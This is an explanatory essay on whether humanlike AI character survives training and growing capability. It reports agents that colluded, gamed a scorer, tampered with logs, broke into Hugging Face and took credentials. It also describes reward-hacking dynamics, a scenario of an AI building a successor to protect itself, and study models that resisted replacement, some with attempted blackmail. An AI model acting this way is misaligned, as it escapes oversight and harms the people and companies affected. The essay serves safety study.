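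To defend the claim that imitation can't go far, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. People in a similar position invented language, science and industry with no outside help. The models would have to decide which of their new ideas to keep, and their errors would pile up unless they checked those ideas against some standard of success. Byrnes argues that this standard would in effect be an objective, and that learning from it over the centuries would dilute what the models had absorbed from human writing.

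The best reply from Byrnes's readers is that the people who invented science were also pursuing results, and most of them weren't ruthless. A model that imitated people well enough would learn how they make discoveries, and might also acquire their social instincts. Byrnes answers that a model can imitate Joe today, and Joe after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, but not the learning that happens in between. If he is right, present models are imperfect imitators, but it doesn't follow that a better imitator would have to become ruthless.

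Another reader thinks a good character would more likely than not survive, provided developers keep training it while the model learns. People interpret new experiences in light of values they already have. They also notice when achieving a smaller goal has meant losing something they care about, and a model might learn to check itself in the same way. The reader doubts that search and imitation are the only options, since people learn a great deal just from being surprised.

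A third objection is that current models may not get almost all their abilities from pretraining. Byrnes admits it isn't obvious that they do. One commenter pointed out that developers now devote a growing share of training to reinforcement learning, so evidence from older models may no longer apply.

Byrnes is persuasive about systems that rely on search alone. He notes that nobody knows how to build a program that beats every human at Go without making it a relentless maximizer of its chance of winning. But the dilemma also requires that search remove what a system learned by imitation, and his support for that claim is mainly the thought experiment.

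### What a score rewards

Reinforcement learning creates selection pressure, because it strengthens behaviors according to what they achieve. Suppose a model can solve a set of programming tasks honestly 40 percent of the time, and can trick the scorer 90 percent of the time. At first it tries the trick in 1 attempt out of 100. In a simplified version of training, each round multiplies the share of each method by its success rate:

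new odds of cheating = old odds × (0.9 / 0.4)

The odds that the model cheats more than double every round. It cheats in 57 percent of its attempts after six rounds and in 97 percent after ten. If the tasks are impossible, honest work never succeeds, so training can reward only cheating.

None of this requires the model to want a high score. Natural selection favored people who had many children, but it produced people who mostly wanted food, sex and company. A model could similarly acquire just a habit of editing the tests that check its work, but that habit would fail wherever the model couldn't edit the tests. If developers train a model on thousands of different tasks, the behavior that succeeds most widely is to find out what each scorer accepts and find a way to supply it, which is already a kind of search.

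Dario Amodei counters, in the essay discussed at the start, that training can also shape how a model does a task. Suppose a reviewer in the example reads the model's work, catches 70 percent of the tricks and gives them no credit. Cheating then succeeds only 27 percent of the time, less often than honest work, and the odds of cheating fall by about a third each round. So selection pressure need not favor ruthlessness. But a trick that the reviewer can't detect still succeeds 90 percent of the time, so the same training would favor better-hidden tricks. Amodei is right as long as the people or models who grade the work can see how the model did it.

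Developers can also penalize a system for departing from a pattern of good behavior. Ghasemi and Crowley describe a method that maximizes

average reward − λ × (distance from the pattern)

where the distance measures how far the system's choices differ from those of a virtuous model. In a simple game, a larger λ kept the system closer to the virtuous choice. With a large enough λ, the system behaves well even when cheating pays. The developer has to supply the virtuous pattern, which is difficult for complicated work, and a large λ may also make the system worse at its task.

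### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The nonprofit METR investigated with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, and reported the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents were supposed to work in isolation on a cybersecurity test that included impossible tasks. According to Redwood Research, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

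In a summary with the same title (2026), Greenblatt writes that within four hours the agents found a way to cheat on any task in the test. They then spent days working out how to make the scorer accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* quotes the investigators' conclusion that the attack seemed "primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer". Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that the agents kept coordinating after they had the answers.

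This looks much like outcome maximization. When one method wasn't enough, the agents looked for others, and they tried to remove obstacles that might have exposed them. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger thezvi (2026) calls this behavior "exactly what has been predicted". The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the agents also gained access to computers inside OpenAI and obtained secret credentials. Omohundro would expect an agent pursuing almost any goal to do this.

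The reported goal was very narrow, however. These agents apparently wanted a scorer to accept their answers, and the published findings on their motives don't point to any larger ambition. One could call this a task habit, but not a reflex like those of Grace's household robot, because the agents divided up the work and did research instead of repeating the first trick.

Some of the agents also gave up their own success for the group. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes an agent that wrote "We should obey collective", tried to delay, and then apparently let itself be persuaded to run an experiment that would make its own attempt fail. An agent that cared only about its own score wouldn't have done this. An agent that wanted the group to defeat the scorer might have, just as an agent trying to minimize lies would tell one lie to prevent five. An agent might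 also have done it out of loyalty, like a member of a bad gang, and the reluctance and talk of obedience fit this explanation slightly better. If that is right, these agents had something like life among equals, and it made them worse. Byrnes's theory allows for this, since a drive to win approval supports whatever norms the group has.

Roughly 500 of the agents on the board didn't join the attack, and one reportedly refused because it judged another agent's uploads to be malicious. Overall, the evidence best fits agents that searched very capably for a narrow result and whose characters were usually too weak to stop them. This explanation doesn't require a single goal that governed everything they did, but their behavior was still dangerous.

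The evidence about motives is weak, though. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts. According to Mother Jones, they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had lied. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was "very credulous" about the agents' own reasoning. OpenAI also set the terms of the investigation.

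The cause is uncertain as well. Before the report came out, The Decoder reported that METR wanted investigators to ask what motives lie behind such incidents and how training produces them. Reinforcement learning on tasks with flawed scorers is an obvious possible cause, but the break-in happened during a test, and the agents' conduct in a test can't show what earlier training had rewarded. A useful experiment would put the same agents in a copy of the test where breaking in could no longer affect the score. They should stop trying to break in if they cared only about the score, but continue if they valued access for its own sake.

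### Training a character on purpose

Developers can also train a character directly, and researchers outside the large companies have begun to test how well this works. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave three small models 11 characters, including humorous, loving and malevolent ones. For each character they wrote a "constitution" of about ten statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease". A larger model answered questions in that character, and the researchers trained the small model to favour those answers over its own. They then had the small model write 10,000 reflections on its character and hold 2,000 conversations with itself, and trained it on those too.

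To measure the result, the researchers told each model to adopt one of two traits without saying which, and had another model judge which it had chosen. They did this 25,000 times with about 150 traits to rank each model's preferences. The three models' rankings correlated at 0.44 on average before training, and at 0.87 after all three had trained on the loving constitution.

The characters were also fairly hard to dislodge. When the researchers told the models to stop role-playing and answer as their real selves, trained models stayed in character more often than models that had only been instructed to play the part. In another test, the original model answered a question in its usual voice, and the trained model then had to continue. A program scored 0.95 out of 1 at recognizing the intended character in the continuation for two of the models, and 0.86 for the third. Without the reflections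 and self-conversations, the scores were between 0.66 and 0.84.

But these tests mostly measured how the models spoke. When someone asked where to buy steroids, the caring, sarcastic and poetic versions of one model all declined, each in its own style. Speaking in a consistent style is not evidence that a model would refuse to cheat when cheating would benefit it. The method also instilled a malevolent character, so it can produce a bad character as readily as a good one.

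Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, tested whether a little training in good conduct spreads, as a narrow bad habit did in the insecure-code experiment. They began with a small model that gave unsafe answers to more than 90 percent of harmful requests. They trained versions of it on four constitutions, based respectively on consequentialism, duty, virtue, and subordination to humans. For some versions, the safety examples covered only one subject, either harassment or illegal acts. Even the least successful of these versions reduced its rate of harmful responses on a broad safety test by about 56 percentage points.

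The versions also differed from one another in ways that the refusals alone don't explain. When asked about 360 ethical statements, the consequentialist versions agreed more with utilitarian statements and less with statements about duty, and the duty-based versions did the opposite. Honest Nora and the lie minimizer would both refuse to help a shoplifter, but the models in this experiment seem to have learned something from such refusals about the reasons behind them. The subordinate character carried over less clearly. The virtue result is hard to interpret because the original model already tended to agree with virtue ethics. These results rest on the models' stated beliefs, which often fail to predict what models do.

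A developer might want a character that has little use for power. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, whose co-authors include Elliott Thornley, tried to train models to be averse to risking their resources. The idea is that people could then pay a badly aligned AI system to cooperate, because it would prefer a modest, reliable payment to a small chance of seizing a fortune. They gave the character an exact utility function for an amount of money *x* in dollars:

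u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)

This function rises quickly at first and then levels off just below 0. A coin flip for $100 is worth about $38 to such an agent, whereas an agent that ignored risk would value it at $50. A guaranteed $300 scores about −0.05. The agent would prefer a gamble that pays nothing if it fails only if the chance of success is above 95 percent, however large the prize. This agent is a representable maximizer by design, although more money soon becomes almost worthless to it.

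The researchers trained four models, with 9 to 31 billion parameters, on 960 open-ended situations that left out the kind of numerical menu used in the main test. All four became more risk-averse, though the two Gemma models learned the character much more fully than the two Qwen models. When the researchers changed the format of the test, the best Qwen versions made the intended choice 90 and 95 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 percent for versions trained on the original menus. On Gemma, the versions trained on menus did as well or better. On all four models, statements such as "I am risk-averse" worked better than procedures for particular situations. The persona selection model would predict this, since such statements describe who the assistant is.

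The training had side effects. The largest Gemma model became too cautious, turning down even favorable gambles in a test of whether it had learned the right degree of caution. All four models also became more inclined to prefer a reward now to a larger one later, an unintended and more surprising change. Changes in power-seeking were small, and changes in the models' stated wish to survive went in different directions. The stronger preference for immediate reward might make a model less inclined to pursue long plans for gaining power, but it could also make the model more inclined to cheat on the task at hand.

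## Would a humanlike character hold as ability grows?

Most of the models in the character-training experiments were small, and developers are aiming for systems with abilities that no person has had. An assistant that resembles a person today might become more coherent as it improves, as Omohundro expects. Or its character might stay the same but lead to different conduct, because it could do things it couldn't do before.

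### Do smarter agents behave more coherently?

Unlike Omohundro, the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein suspected that agents tend to become less coherent as they become more intelligent. He proposed this "hot mess theory" in 2023 and tested it with a small survey. Scientists he knew listed 60 AI models, living creatures, well-known people and institutions. Five people ranked them all by intelligence and six ranked them by coherence, without knowing his hypothesis. Within each category, the entities ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

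He called this a pilot experiment. The raters mostly agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, perhaps because the question combined several things, including how well a single fixed utility function explained an entity's behavior and whether the entity was a "hot mess of self-undermining behavior". A man with a job, a garden and three children pursues more goals than a sea anemone, but he need not undermine any of them. Sohl-Dickstein also noted that clever behavior may look incoherent only because we can't follow it, and that an agent could become more effective while becoming less coherent. If its abilities grew tenfold while the share it used coherently fell by half, it would be five times as effective.

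He later helped to replace these opinions with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether a model that gets something wrong does so in the same way every time. They divided its error into bias, which is how far its average answer is from the right one, and variance, which is how much its answers scatter around their own average:

error = bias² + variance

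error incoherence = variance / error

Suppose a company repeatedly asks several models to order 100 chairs.

| What the model orders | Bias² | Variance | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 110 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 half the time, 110 half the time | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 100 half the time, 120 half the time | 100 | 100 | 0.5 |

The first model behaves as if it wanted 110 chairs. The second is just unreliable.

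Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. Since harder questions take longer, the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had more scattered errors than the shorter ones but were about as accurate. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it responded differently almost every time.

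Size had a less consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Variance accounted for a smaller share of their remaining errors on easy questions, but its share stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though that last trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they got better at aiming for the right point sooner than they got better at moving steadily toward it.

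Critics replied that the argument about maximizers depends on a different kind of coherence. If the correct order is 100 chairs, a model that orders 99 half the time and 101 the other half has an error incoherence of 1, although it is nearly perfect, while a broken model that always orders 7 scores 0. In a revised summary, Hägele and colleagues stress that they measured what errors consist of, not how often they occur.

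Consistent failure can also come from a lack of skill. In an example from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 attempted tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed ones, variance would account for only a sixth of its error. GPT-5 would then look quite coherent by this measure, even though its consistent failures give no reason to think it wanted to fail.

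Another objection is that the difference between long and short attempts has a second explanation. A short argument may make only one wrong answer to a question look plausible, while longer arguments can do so for several. Answers from longer attempts at that question would then vary more, whichever model was answering.

The results are still weak evidence against a hidden goal, because an agent that skilfully pursued the wrong goal should usually fail in the same direction. But the models date from 2025, and most of the tasks had a known right answer. Hägele and colleagues warn that bias could come to dominate if developers reward the wrong thing, because a capable model would then reliably do the wrong thing. The agents that spent days trying to fool a scorer, harming Hugging Face in the process, may be an example.

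Other work points toward greater coherence. Models become more consistent with size and longer reasoning, and *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) describes training that makes them behave the same way when prompts differ only in irrelevant details. Yet their personas drift over long sessions. So models may be gaining consistency in their preferences faster than in their dispositions, which is roughly the opposite of what we would expect if they were simply becoming more like people.

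People don't usually gain ability and coherence by the same means. To get more done, they might take courses, earn money or befriend powerful people. Someone trying to resolve her conflicting desires might instead go on long walks or try very different ways of living, and she could spend years at it while achieving little else. One objection is that anyone who builds a successful company must already be coherent in the sense that matters, because she doesn't keep undoing her own work. That is true of her work on the company, but she may still be deeply torn about whether to have children.

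### How long models can keep going

Developers are working hard to improve one kind of coherence, the ability to complete long tasks. METR measures progress by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimating the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This "time horizon" was under four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. These times reflect how difficult the tasks are for people, and models usually take much less time on the tasks they can do. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task.

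The test is becoming too easy to measure the newest models reliably. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that its suite had relatively few tasks the newest models couldn't do. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' November update for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), covers abilities useful in AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and the models did worse where the work called for judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

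The growth rate of AI time horizons looks more certain than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 12-hour horizon might really be 5 hours or 28. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

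Ordinary work is messier than METR's tasks. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports OpenAI's figures for research inside the company. In October 2026, its agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help, up from 23 percent in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent over the same period. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that horizons on real work are far shorter, and growing more slowly, than forecasts based on METR's chart suggest. Still, these agents can stay on a task for much longer than they could a few months earlier.

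### An assignment and an aim

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, defines coherence as keeping one's actions consistent with a single, evolving picture of the goal and the plan. It adds that the limit is often in the "harness", the software that lets a model use tools, store notes and retry failed steps. The same model can complete longer tasks in a better harness. So some of the coherence belongs to the model and harness together, much as a hospital ward can follow a treatment plan for weeks even though each nurse goes home after eight hours.

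Keeping to a task is also different from trying to maximize an outcome of one's own. Suppose an assistant has spent two days moving a company's records to a new system when the manager cancels the project. An assistant that was following instructions would stop. One that wanted the records moved would have a reason to continue in secret or to persuade the manager to resume the project. It might also look for more records to move when it had no other work. Both assistants could have the same time horizon on METR's tasks, because those tasks don't include a cancellation like this one.

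Researchers disagree about which assistant today's models resemble. Some point out that models rarely look for extra work, while others have run experiments in which following instructions doesn't seem to explain everything a model did. Byrnes expects future systems to resemble the second assistant once they rely on search.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the first assistant in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an essay he wrote shortly before joining Anthropic. If a user tells it to make money over ten years, it will plan far ahead and look for whatever works. It does so because that is what following the instruction involves, much as a good person may work tenaciously to save children because goodness requires it. Other copies of the same system will have other instructions, so they need not share any long-term goal. Carlsmith concedes that an assistant working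 on a long project still has some reason to gain power, since power would help it succeed, so something else has to stop it from doing so.

### Does human restraint depend on weakness?

A woman who wants to run her city is limited by rivals, laws and her need for sleep, and she will die within a few decades. She can't make a thousand copies of herself to staff city hall, or remove her own doubts. If she never tries to seize power, we can't easily tell how much of her restraint comes from her character and how much from knowing that she would fail. An AI system might face far fewer of these limits.

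Experiments that give people a little power have produced conflicting results. In 2015 Samuel Bendahan and colleagues had leaders divide money between themselves and their followers. The leaders could take more for themselves in ways that left the group with less in total, and those with more followers or more freedom of choice did so more often. More honest leaders behaved better at first, but honesty didn't protect them from the effect of holding power.

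In 2012, Katherine DeCelles and colleagues reported a more hopeful result from a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment. Feeling powerful was associated with less selfish behavior among people who saw being moral as central to who they were, and with more selfish behavior among those who saw it as a minor part.

One famous finding about power has mostly failed to hold up. A 2010 experiment suggested that standing or sitting in an expansive "power pose" changed people's hormones and made them take more risks. When Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated the test with 200 people, those who held the poses said they felt more powerful, but their hormones and risk-taking didn't change.

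The stakes in all these experiments were modest, and every participant was subject to the law. The results make it likely that character affects what people do with power, but they can't show whether anyone's character would hold if no one could effectively oppose them. The case of Robert Moses, who spent forty years building up his powers, gives some reason to doubt that it would.

### The same preferences with better options

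Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with many preferences will probably have at least one that no amount of resources can fully satisfy. Ruth, the accountant who plays the cello, might have all the friends, exercise and music she wants, but also want her favorite recordings to survive as long as possible. She could always build another vault to protect them. On this argument, one such wish, however mild, makes the whole mixture of preferences insatiable.

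Carlsmith replies that having some reason to take over the world is different from deciding to try. An agent also considers how content it is without the extra power, how much it dislikes the means, and how bad it would be to fail. Here is a simplified version of the decision, where the gain is measured against the best the agent could do legitimately:

value of seizing power = p × gain − (1 − p) × cost of failing − dislike of the means

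Suppose the agent would gain only 5 from succeeding, lose 50 from failing, and lose 3 either way because it dislikes the means. If the chance of success, p, is one half, the attempt is worth 2.5 − 25 − 3 = −25.5, so the agent holds back. If p is 0.99, the attempt is worth 4.95 − 0.5 − 3 = 1.45, and the agent goes ahead. Its preferences are the same in both cases, but someone who had known it for years while its chances were poor would have seen only restraint.

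A stronger dislike of the means would help. At a strength of 6, even certain success would not be worth it. But the dislike applies to particular means, such as lying, and a very capable agent may find a route to power that involves no lies. Carlsmith calls this the problem of the "nearest unblocked neighbor". If there are thousands of routes, a list of forbidden ones will probably miss some. He notes that on the traditional argument even an AI with ideal human virtues would take over the world, though it would do so virtuously. He also does not favor absolute prohibitions, because they would make an AI too cautious to be useful.

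He is more hopeful about AI systems of intermediate ability, partly because people can still limit the options open to them. He also thinks that rules about actions tolerate mistakes better than goals do. An AI that has learned a concept slightly different from honesty, which he calls "schmonesty", may still behave honestly in nearly every case that comes up, just as two honest people can disagree about strange hypothetical cases and both be trustworthy. A program with a slightly odd idea of cats can still sort photographs of them well, but we should trust it less to design the most catlike image possible. An agent like honest Nora uses honesty to rule options out and then chooses among the rest on other grounds, so it isn't searching for the most honest option possible.

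Carlsmith calls this an intuition and would like to see rigorous arguments on both sides. He also thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on systems smarter than people, with strange motives, to turn down power.

### What an agent would keep on reflection

A more capable agent could also think harder about its own motives. It might notice that its honesty keeps it from getting things it wants, and look for a way to remove that trait. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario about the near future, an AI called Agent-4 has many conflicting habits and can't work out which of them are its real goals. It postpones the question and builds a successor whose only purpose is to keep Agent-4 safe and powerful. Agent-4 does this without ever becoming coherent, because it only has to see that power will be useful whatever it later decides to want. A muddled character therefore offers less protection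 than the argument from human character might suggest.

But an agent has to reflect with the values it already has. A woman who works out how much she could have made by lying may be glad she didn't lie and resolve to stay as she is. Carlsmith doubts that the pressure to make one's preferences coherent is strong enough to override such a resolve. People who want to succeed usually gain more from charm and energy than from becoming immune to money pumps, and the theorems don't involve time, so an agent can care at each moment about not lying at that moment without violating them. As Grace points out, coherence may become more likely without becoming inevitable, so an agent could still accept a small loss to keep its scruples.

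Reflection could equally lead someone to drop a scruple after deciding that it is only a leftover from a strict childhood. We can't assume that an AI would value the limits its developers gave it, particularly if it learned them as rules that other people wanted it to follow.

### Virtue that won't step aside

An agent could also keep its character and be dangerous because of it. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, trained models on three constitutions. The "virtuous" one drew on Aristotle and asked for honesty, justice, the pursuit of excellence, autonomy and a sense of self-worth. The "subordinate" one drew on Aristotle's account of the natural slave and asked for obedience and acceptance of one's assigned function. The third was a general mixture of helpful and harmless principles. For each constitution, a model criticized sample answers and rewrote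 them to fit the constitution, and the researchers trained on the rewritten answers. They used Mistral-7B first and then two larger models, Qwen3.5-35B and Mistral Large.

To measure dispositions that would be dangerous in a very powerful AI, the researchers asked the models whether they endorsed 779 statements about such things as gaining power and escaping human monitoring. They also put the larger models into realistic situations. In 50 conversations, a user pressed the model to give up something like computing resources or the freedom to act without approval. In 240 other scenarios, the model read staff emails showing, for instance, that the organization planned to replace it. Separate tests covered ordinary misuse, such as requests for help with weapons or harassment.

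The virtuous versions took the risky side most often, and the subordinate versions least. Further training in virtue made the general "helpful and harmless" model endorse more of the risky statements, while further training in subordination made it endorse fewer. But the subordinate versions were the most willing to help with ordinary harmful requests, while the virtuous versions were about as safe as the general ones. The contrast between virtuous and subordinate versions also appeared in the realistic scenarios, so it wasn't limited to what the models said about themselves.

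The title claims more than the experiments can support. A constitution that asks for autonomy and self-worth should produce a model that stands up for itself, so some of the result shows only that the training worked. In the email scenarios, a model counted as resisting even if it only argued or asked for the decision to be reconsidered, as a conscientious employee would. Attempted blackmail was counted the same way. Del Pinal and colleagues say that they measured dispositions and didn't establish what ultimate goals such an AI would have. A constitution that put more weight on humility might give a different result.

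The virtuous versions were acting in character when they resisted. We admire a colleague who stands her ground partly because the rest of us can overrule her, and we might not be able to overrule a far more capable AI with the same trait. A more stable character would only make the AI resist more reliably. The subordinate versions gave way more easily, but also to users who wanted help with a crime.
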